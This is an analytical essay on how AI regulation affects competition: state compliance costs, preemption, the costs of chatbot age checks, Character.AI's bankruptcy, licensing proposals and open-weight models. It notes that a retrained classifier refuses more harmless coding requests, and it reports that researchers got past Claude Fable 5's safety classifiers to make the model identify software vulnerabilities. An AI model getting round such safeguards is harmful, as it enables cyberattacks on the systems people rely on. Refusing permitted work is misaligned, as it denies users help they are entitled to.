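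The formula assumes that every firm operates in every state. A small firm can sometimes start in a few states and face fewer laws, though this is harder for software sold online. The formula also assumes that a firm can obey all the laws with one version of its product. If one state required something that another prohibited, a developer would need separate versions, and d could exceed 1.

### Near-copies of SB 53

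California and New York copied from each other's AI legislation. After New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, SB 53's author added some of its provisions to the California bill, Brennen said in an interview with Lima-Strong (*How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*, 2025). New York later amended its law to match California's. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

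Advocacy groups have helped spread the model. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that two nonprofits, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, lobbied for similar safety-plan bills in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Laws that share a template cost developers less to comply with than laws that differ, though the article treats the coordination as a reason for suspicion.

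A framework written for California should meet most of New York's requirements. Illinois differs more because it requires a yearly outside audit, which would add about a sixth to the $3 million, using The Future Society's figure. If New York's faster incident reporting and other differences add another tenth, complying with all three laws would cost about 1.3F, or $3.8 million, before New York's supervision fee. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold would then spend about 0.8% of its revenue instead of 0.6%.

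Developers may follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many to do. That would remove most of the duplication, though one state would in effect set the national rule. It would have little effect on start-ups, because all three states impose their main duties only on large developers.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado has the best-known state AI law not copied from SB 53. The original version, passed in 2024, required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful bias in decisions that software makes or influences. It never took effect. Legislators delayed it until June 30, 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

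Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that materially influences decisions about a person's job, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care or public benefits. A business that uses such software must tell people about it and explain any unfavorable decision within 30 days. It must also let people correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, ask a human to reconsider. The developer must give its business customers documentation of the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations.

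These duties apply to businesses of every size (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but exempt most businesses that have less than about $28 million in revenue and handle data on fewer than 100,000 people or households a year.

The two states' laws also cover different uses of software. Suppose software ranks job applicants and a recruiter makes the final choice. Colorado's law applies if the ranking affects who gets the job. California's does not apply if the recruiter understands the ranking, considers other information and has the authority to disregard it. Where both laws apply, California requires a detailed notice in advance and either an opt-out or an appeal, while Colorado requires most of its explanation after a refusal. A company could use some of the same documentation for both laws, but much less than it could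 for SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Several laws like Colorado's could be a serious expense for a small company. If a start-up with $2 million in revenue spent $50,000 complying with the first law, and each additional law cost 80% as much, five laws would cost it $210,000, or more than 10% of revenue. Some of this expense would not favor large firms, because the cost of human review rises with the number of decisions reviewed.

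The start-ups at risk, however, are mostly not trying to build frontier models. Colorado's law excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets them for decisions such as hiring or lending and their usage policy prohibits that use. A company that turns someone else's general model into a hiring tool normally takes on the developer's duties itself. OpenAI and Moonshot could therefore avoid most of the law with a clause in their terms of use, an option unavailable to a ten-person company selling hiring software. Any entrenchment would mainly benefit large makers of hiring or lending software.

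The cost of complying with Colorado's law is unclear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, but Crenshaw notes that this statement does not bind future enforcement.

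### What do differing privacy laws cost?

The best-known estimate of the cost of differing state laws concerns privacy. In *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, Daniel Castro, Luke Dascoli and Gillian Diebold (2022) estimated that fifty state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, including $20 billion to $23 billion for small businesses. The researchers' employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that receives funding from technology companies and favors a single federal law.

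The estimate depends heavily on the number of laws and how much they overlap. Only about twenty states had broad privacy laws by the start of 2026, and most of those laws follow a similar template, so a company can reuse much of its work. Many of them also exempt businesses with few customers. The estimate includes indirect losses, such as less effective advertising, which an equally strict federal law would also cause.

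The figures also don't show that small firms would suffer most. Their share of the cost is about a fifth, while small businesses, usually defined as those with fewer than 500 employees, produce more than two-fifths of US output. If the study's definition is similar, its estimate implies that small firms would bear a lighter burden relative to their output than large ones.

### The fight over preemption

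A federal law could preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the moratorium.

President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court if they were not "minimally burdensome." It also directed the Commerce Department to explore withholding broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. The order called for federal law to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety and data centers.

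Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 39 a year earlier, and thinks the federal pressure may have contributed. But the legislative calendar could explain four of the ten states in that drop, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota all passed AI laws in 2025 and hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years.

On June 4, 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan put forward the most ambitious proposal in Congress, which would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have to be audited twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. One safety group said it did too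 little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass any major AI law before the midterm elections (News From The States, *‘Dumbfounds us all’*, 2026).

### Who wants preemption?

Large companies and start-up investors have both asked for national rules. On December 1, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, called for "a consistent national approach", according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the Constitution already prevents states from placing excessive burdens on interstate commerce, and that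 proposals in California and New York risked doing so. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law restricting the sale of pork from other states.

Large companies' support for federal preemption of state laws suggests that they expect differing laws to cost them more than they would gain from weaker competition. Otherwise, they should want to keep those laws. The laws could still hurt small firms more than large ones.

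It is also unclear whether either group objects to the differences between state laws or to regulation itself. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules, so it would have appealed to people with either objection. A company's position on a federal law as strict as the strictest state law would be more revealing, because such a law would remove the differences but keep the duties.

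Defenders of state laws answer that Congress may never act. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's frontier law, he said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In the interview with Lima-Strong, Hayley Tsukayama, who follows state technology laws, recalled people expecting a federal privacy law in 2010.

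Tsukayama also argued that states learn from one another's attempts. Colorado replaced its broad law before it took effect, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill. If Congress had adopted Colorado's original approach nationwide, correcting it would have required another act of Congress. But companies have to keep track of these changes, and a start-up without a legal department may struggle to learn whether a law applies to it.

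### Would one federal rule favor size less?

A single federal rule would help small firms most if it replaced state laws that apply to them and overlap little, such as a series of different laws on automated decisions. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have done almost the opposite, because it overrode laws on AI development. It would have suspended the near-copies of SB 53, which overlap heavily and largely spare small companies, but probably kept Colorado's rules for businesses that use AI.

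It also would not necessarily have saved large developers money. If its other duties cost as much as SB 53's, two audits a year would bring the total to about $4 million, slightly more than the estimated $3.8 million for the three state laws.

Small developers would have more to lose from a federal rule without a revenue threshold. If the rule required every developer to hire a $3 million compliance team, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 6% of it on compliance, even though it had only one law to obey.

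## Who can afford child-safety and age-check rules for chatbots?

Most laws that protect children from chatbots have no revenue threshold. They also come more directly from public anger than other AI rules do, because they followed lawsuits by parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Many of the companies these laws cover run companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character.

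### What do the laws require?

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers anyone who offers Californians a companion chatbot, meaning one that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) requires operators to publish a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people they are talking to software if they might otherwise be misled. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *California SB 243*.

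SB 243 does not require age checks, so a small company can comply without buying any. It may still need a lawyer to find out whether the law applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that a company could be unsure whether its customers' repeated conversations count as "sustained."

Bans on companion chatbots for minors are harder to obey without checking ages. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill that would prohibit companion chatbots for anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would also bar minors from AI companions. As introduced, it would make companies check the age of every chatbot user, including users of general assistants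 such as ChatGPT, and a typed-in birthdate would not be enough.

Congress is considering several competing bills. The House approved a package on children's online safety in late June 2026 (PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026)). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, which also cover chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted have proposed a milder companion-chatbot bill, which would require safeguards for parents and prohibit romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

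States introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Which products a bill covers can matter as much as what it requires. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general assistants would leave companion apps with compliance costs that ChatGPT and Gemini avoid, even if teenagers used all of them for company.

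Since July 2025, Britain has required strong age checks for services that provide pornography, including chatbots that generate it. In March 2026, Australia extended age checks to companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material. In both countries, the duty depends on what a chatbot can produce and applies regardless of its operator's revenue.

### How do companies check ages?

The most reliable common age check has users photograph an identity document and take a selfie for comparison. It is expensive and excludes people without documents. The payments company Stripe has listed a price of $1.50 per document check, though large buyers can pay less. In a 2023 case about a Texas law on pornography sites, a federal court cited a cost of at least $40,000 per 100,000 checks, or 40 cents each.

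Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms in 2024, the best was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photos, and error rates were almost always higher for women. With errors that large, the software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services therefore often set a higher passing age, such as 25, and ask anyone who looks younger for a document.

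Software can also predict age from account activity, such as the topics someone discusses and the hours they are active. Most users never notice this. Suppose a service has a million users, including 100,000 minors, and its software catches 90% of the minors but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. Checking those adults at 50 cents each would cost $22,500, compared with $500,000 to check every user. But the software would miss 10,000 minors, which a strict law might not allow.

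In the last method, a phone's operating system or app store passes on the age that someone entered when setting up the device. This costs an app developer almost nothing per user, but the age is accurate only if that person entered it correctly.

### Revenue per user can matter more than size

At $0.50 per age check, checking one million users costs $500,000 for a start-up or a large company. The checks would take 5% of annual revenue at a service that earns $10 a year from each user, but would exceed the annual revenue of one that earns $0.30 per user.

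More generally, suppose a company has N users, earns r dollars a year from each, and pays p dollars per check for a share q of them. It also has a fixed cost F for lawyers and software. In the first year, compliance takes this share of its revenue:

pq/r + F/(Nr)

The number of users appears only in the second term. The table shows the first term at $0.50 a check.

| Annual revenue per user | Cost if everyone needs a paid check (% of revenue) | Cost if one in ten does (%) |
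|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | 167 | 17 |
| $5.30 (Character.AI) | 9.4 | 0.9 |
| $10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| $40 (OpenAI, roughly) | 1.3 | 0.1 |

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) is the source for the revenue-per-user figure for Character.AI, the best-known companion app. It reports about 12 million monthly users and $5.3 million in revenue for August 2026. The OpenAI figure assumes a billion users and includes revenue from businesses, so the figure for ChatGPT alone is probably lower.

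A small company that charges its users can be better off than a large one that relies on advertising. An app with 20,000 subscribers who each pay $60 a year would spend 0.8% of its revenue on checking all of them and another 8.3% on $100,000 in fixed costs. Character.AI would spend 9.4% on checks and under 0.2% on the same fixed costs. The total burden is almost the same share of revenue for both, although Character.AI's revenue is more than 50 times larger.

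Free trials raise the cost of age checks per paying customer. If the law requires a check before the first conversation and only one in twenty people who sign up becomes a paying customer, a service that pays $0.50 per check spends $10 on checks for each paying customer. It could reduce this by asking for payment first, but that would drive away people who want to try the service.

### Where does size still help?

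A large company can build its own age-prediction software. If that costs $5 million, the cost per user is half a cent for a service with a billion users and $5 for one with a million. If an outside check costs 50 cents per user, building the software is cheaper than checking everyone only for services with more than ten million users. Smaller companies can buy prediction from a vendor that spreads the development cost over many customers, though they may have less data on their users and so get less accurate results.

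Legal risk is harder to share. If 2,000 users each won $1,000 under SB 243, the $2 million in damages would equal a small start-up's annual revenue and about 0.005% of OpenAI's. Insurance would normally spread this risk, but in 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. A company as rich as Google can pay such claims from its own funds.

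Limited liability has the opposite effect. Investors in a start-up can lose only what they put in, so a $100 million lawsuit threatens them no more than one for everything the company owns. The threat of a huge verdict may therefore do less to make a small company careful than a large one, which has more to lose. A duty to check ages in advance applies even to companies that could never pay for the harm they might cause.

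### Did child-safety rules bankrupt Character.AI?

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it acted after several lawsuits and also introduced an age-check system. According to PiunikaWeb (2025), most checks used login information, activity and other signals, and users could send an identity document to an outside company, Persona, if those were not enough. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle lawsuits over harm to minors, including two suicides. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12.

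Age checks were probably a small part of the problem. Character.AI had operating losses of $8 million to $9 million a month. Even checking all 12 million of its monthly users, at 50 cents each, would have cost $6 million, or about three weeks of those losses. If only a tenth had needed a paid check, the cost would have been $600,000.

The company also lost customers by barring teenagers, but its monthly revenue peaked after the ban. Advertising revenue rose from $0.5 million a month in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. Revenue might have risen further if teenagers had stayed, though they were probably less likely than adults to pay.

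Computing was a much larger expense. Character.AI spent $56.1 million on it from January through August 2026, an average of $7 million a month, which was more than the company earned in its best month. The problem also predated California's law. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites a report that the company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024. Its subscriptions brought in only about $0.6 million in January of that year.

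Lawsuits may have determined when Character.AI failed. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company told the court that legal costs contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also lost large sums but have survived by raising more money. Rijo reports that lawsuits and regulators scared away Character.AI's investors. Legal pressure can therefore cause a company that depends on new investment to fail, even if its legal bills are modest compared with its other costs.

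No incumbent has so far acquired the service through the bankruptcy. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the bidding for the app, its brand and its models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, traces the bidder to the investment firm Octave Advisors. The bidder offered more than $32 million, and Disney won a license to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale needs court approval, and 42 state attorneys general have tried to block it over the privacy of users' chats, including children's.

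Character.AI had stopped competing at the frontier before the bankruptcy. In 2024 Google hired its founders and licensed its technology in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. By 2026 the company was adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own. The Google deal, which arguably let an incumbent absorb a challenger, came before any state had passed a companion-chatbot law.

Other companion apps have continued to grow. Together they earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

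### How did OpenAI respond?

OpenAI also faced lawsuits over teenage suicides, the first in August 2025. It released a teen version of ChatGPT a year later. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that users get this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The chatbot must not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Parents can link accounts, set quiet hours and receive warnings in some high-risk situations.

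OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can make mistakes, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Adults misclassified as teenagers can verify their age through Persona, which Character.AI also used. Both companies therefore had access to similar age-check technology, but OpenAI had the advantage of enough money and staff to build a second product for users it identified as minors.

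That advantage lets OpenAI keep teenage customers, some of whom will go on using ChatGPT as adults, while Character.AI stopped offering its main product to the same age group. A rule that permits a well-designed teen version but makes it expensive could therefore favor large developers more than a complete ban, which would take teenage users away from every developer. Still, OpenAI's teen version does not directly replace what Character.AI offered, because its rules exclude the romantic and emotionally dependent relationships that worried parents.

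A comparison of two companies can't separate the effect of size from differences in their products. Character.AI sold companionship, and many of its users were children, so even with OpenAI's money it would have faced more legal trouble than the maker of a general assistant.

### Small services that closed or left

Some services have responded to child-safety laws by blocking users in the places that passed them. Janitor AI, a role-play chatbot service known for sexual content, blocked British users in July 2025 as the country's age-check rules took effect. The social network Bluesky blocked Mississippi a month later, after the state began requiring age checks for every user, and told users that such systems could easily overwhelm smaller providers. Dreamwidth, a volunteer-supported blogging site, also blocked Mississippi. Bluesky had accepted Britain's rules, which let adults who skipped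 the check keep using most of the service, so it left Mississippi because of how that state's law was designed.

A company's exit from the market can benefit society if its service is profitable only because other people bear the harm it causes. Suppose a sexual role-play app earns $0.30 a year per user and can't afford to find out which users are children. If the expected harm to those children exceeds the app's value to adults, society gains when the app closes, even though the market loses a competitor. Exempting small companies would protect services like this one, which the law was meant to stop.

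The argument is much weaker for services that were never dangerous. The Hamster Forum, a British discussion site for pet owners, closed in March 2025 because of the duties the Online Safety Act imposes on sites where users can post. Its volunteers, like the makers of wooden toys after Mattel's recalls, faced a rule written for a problem they had not caused. Exempting services based on what they offer, as Britain's pornography rules do, would spare such sites but still cover small, risky apps.

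Users may also move to services that ignore the law. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (David Lang and colleagues, 2025) studied American states that required age checks for pornography. Searches fell by 51% for the largest site that complied and rose by 48% for the largest site that didn't. These figures don't measure visits. Still, a strict rule for chatbots could bring foreign companion apps more customers, much as strict rules did for unauthorized e-cigarettes.

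*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues against age verification and for parental controls, transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. These measures would cost small services less per user than age verification. But parental controls help only if parents turn them on, and children with inattentive parents may be most at risk.

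### Do age signals from app stores help small companies?

California's AB 1043, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, could remove most of the cost of checking ages. It requires operating systems to collect a user's age during device setup, without requiring a document, and to give app developers an age range on request. For a developer that can rely on this age range, the price per check falls almost to zero, so low revenue per user is no longer a disadvantage. The developer also avoids storing copies of identity documents, which hackers could steal.

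However, under AB 1043, a developer that receives the signal is treated as knowing the user's age range. A companion app that previously didn't know which users were minors would then owe them the protections in SB 243. Building those protections is partly a fixed cost, so small companies would save on age checks but spend more on the protections. This would be better for parents because a company could no longer avoid the duties by not asking users their age.

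Apple and Google would gain some influence, since they control the two main phone operating systems. An app that depends on their age signals has another reason to stay in their stores, where it may pay a commission on sales. A 15% commission on a $10 monthly subscription is $1.50 a month, three times the price of a single 50-cent age check. A chatbot that people use through a web browser might receive no signal and have to pay for its own checks.

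Google makes Gemini, so it also competes with the apps that would depend on it for age signals. It could gain an advantage if Gemini received more detailed or reliable age information than rivals did. A rule that gave every developer the same signal, and made it accessible from the web, would limit that advantage. Apple and Google already control how most apps reach phones, so the signals would probably add only slightly to their power, but could save a small app with millions of free users a substantial amount of money.

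## What would government approval of new models do to challengers?

Disclosure and approval laws might require the same paperwork, but an approval law also makes a developer wait for a regulator's permission to release a model. Waiting can cost a challenger far more than writing reports, because the company must keep paying for staff and computing before it has anything new to sell.

A challenger with fixed costs of $1 billion a year would spend about $83 million for each month it waited for approval, or about 28 times as much as a compliance team that costs $3 million a year. Some of that spending would still be useful, since the company could work on its next model while it waited. An incumbent would lose sales too, but it could keep selling its previous model, which might still be better than the challenger's new one.

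### How long would the wait be?

The wait depends mostly on how close the regulator is to being overloaded. Suppose developers submit λ models a year at random times, and a team of testers can complete an average of μ reviews a year if it is always busy. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from application to decision is

1/(μ − λ) years

The figures in the table are for a team that can complete 12 reviews a year. The last two columns show the waits if half of the applications are for the leading developers' models and the team always takes those next.

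| Applications a year | Average wait, first come, first served (months) | Leaders' wait if they go first (months) | Everyone else's wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| 11 | 12 | 2.7 | 21.3 |

The FDA gave market leaders priority in its e-cigarette reviews, and an AI regulator might reasonably do the same because the most capable models are the most urgent to test. Leaders who go first barely notice that the agency is overloaded, so they have little reason to press for more staff. With ten applications a year, a challenger 64 days behind the leaders, as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was, would reach the market about nine months behind them.

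A deadline for the government's review could limit the damage to challengers. Under Google's proposal for a federal testing body, companies would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But a deadline protects a challenger only if the company can release its model when the agency hasn't decided in time, as American drug companies could before 1962. Otherwise the agency can miss the deadline, as the FDA does with tobacco products.

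### From licensing to testing

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke licenses. Congress did not create the agency, and two years later Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal oversight includes an outside evaluator that could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

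Anthropic has moved the other way. It supported disclosure laws in 2025, but in June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory third-party tests modeled on aviation safety, and for federal power to block or reverse releases that pose unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse.

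The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay leaves open how the blocking would work. In one version, an agency would have to go to court and could act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Developers would not need permission for each release, so this version would delay releases less than licensing would.

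The framework would apply to companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It could therefore cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which would be exempt from the main duties of California's SB 53. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the adviser Eric Miller objects that only rich companies could afford the tests and that a ten-person start-up could not handle the compliance work. But a ten-person start-up would almost certainly be exempt, and a company spending $1 billion a year on research and development could easily afford an audit, which The Future Society estimates would cost about €410,000.

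Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, prefer a self-regulatory body like FINRA, the industry-funded organization that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a version that any American developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Members would elect a minority of the board.

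Thomas warns that incumbents would have an incentive to set the membership threshold in their own favor. A challenger that joined late would also have to follow rules its competitors had helped write, and foreign developers would have to comply without a vote. Thomas's funding plan would burden small companies less. It would charge computing providers a percentage of what customers spend on computing, so a developer's share of the cost would grow with its use.

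None of these proposals is law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a body like FINRA, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that work on a draft order has stalled. An order that President Trump issued on June 2 only encourages developers to share models with the government a month before release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

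The Obernolte–Trahan draft in Congress relies on audits, but a developer might be free to ignore the auditors' recommendations, as Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something*. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have voluntarily agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

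### The Fable 5 restriction

The US government has already forced a frontier model off the market without a licensing law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners working on cyber defense. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

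On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that the Commerce Department had consistently treated remote use of software as outside its export rules, including in three published opinions. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

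It was also unclear what standard Fable had failed to meet. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which remained available. It adds that the Commerce Department's own AI testing center considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic's June framework would have required the government to hold all models of equal capability to the same standard and to allow a quick appeal to a court.

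Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers and significant computing power. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. The White House put similar pressure on OpenAI, and Thomas reports that both restrictions ended through informal negotiations.

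This is evidence against the idea that government control over releases automatically protects incumbents, since Anthropic was the market leader. But Anthropic could withstand the interruption because it still had older models to sell and tens of billions of dollars in annualized revenue. A start-up that lost its only competitive model for 19 days, with no published rule on how to get it back, might have lost its customers and its next round of funding.

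Anthropic also had staff and contacts that a newcomer would probably lack. It had doubled the number of people working on Fable's cyber safeguards in the month before launch, and it was already working with officials on the June 2 order. If a quick decision usually comes to require free computing for government testers, large developers will find it easiest to provide.

### Why are open-weight models harder to approve?

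The same model was safe enough to release to the public with safeguards, as Fable, but safe enough only for selected partners as Mythos. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot ensure that such safeguards stay in place, because anyone who runs the model can leave out the classifiers or retrain it to comply with dangerous requests. The company also cannot repair a flaw after release, which Anthropic was able to do.

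A regulator that approves closed models because of their safeguards would therefore have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do without safeguards. An open-weight model could fail even if an equally capable closed model passed.

Open weights became a political issue in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to the best American models, and the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations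 had signed, but Anthropic had not.

The signatories argued that open weights increase competition among developers and among the cloud, chip and software companies that work with their models. Open weights also let customers avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that wide access helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities.

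Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban. Amodei wrote that forbidding American businesses to use open-weight models would protect American developers from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Amodei supports mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and doubts that openness always favors defenders, because a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon that would take years to defend against.

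Mandatory tests could affect competition much more than reporting duties do. A $3 million compliance team makes an open-weight model slightly more expensive to develop. If the model fails a mandatory test, its developer can't publish it, and other companies can't host it or build on it.

Customers would also lose a cheap alternative. Menlo Ventures' figures on business usage and spending imply that other models cost five to six times as much per unit of use as open-source ones. Part of the difference is probably because the other models are better and are used for harder tasks. Businesses that had to switch could choose cheaper closed models, but the prices of those models might rise without open-weight competitors.

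A US-only rule would restrict competition more reliably than it would prevent attacks. Thomas accepts that determined users would get around any block on foreign models, and expects regulation to work better on businesses than on individuals. Open-weight developers and the incumbents compete for business customers, whereas someone planning an attack could download the weights. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also concludes that restricting access may favor large AI companies and would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

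Thomas suggests a public registry of approved open-weight models, which the government would test at its own expense, saving small developers the cost. But a business using a registered model would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model in a way that weakened its safeguards or made it more dangerous. A cautious business might prefer a closed model for the same reason that websites may have preferred Google after the GDPR.

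### Could the rules be lighter behind the frontier?

Supporters of testing answer that only the most capable models need it. Amodei welcomes proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those built by start-ups and universities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also notes that a self-regulatory body would not need to test every model. A rule limited to the most capable models might at first cover the three leaders and hardly any challengers.

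If the limit is a fixed level of capability, a follower is exempt only until it reaches that level. With a lag like Kimi K3.1 Pro's, the exemption would last about two months. After that, the follower would need approval for capabilities that the leaders were already selling. If it published its weights, it would have to win approval without relying on safeguards.

A threshold based on training computation would exempt efficient followers for longer. DeepSeek trained V3 with less than a third of the 10²⁵ operations that Anthropic's framework sets as its threshold. Followers can also reduce the computation they need through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The rule would then exempt some models that are as dangerous as those it covers. Anthropic accepts that basing the threshold on capabilities may eventually make sense.

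Regulators could instead move the limit with the frontier, so that a developer that stayed six months behind would never need approval. This makes sense for dangers that fade. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders with early access can fix many of them before an open-weight model can find them too. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic would be just as dangerous even if other developers already had equally capable models.

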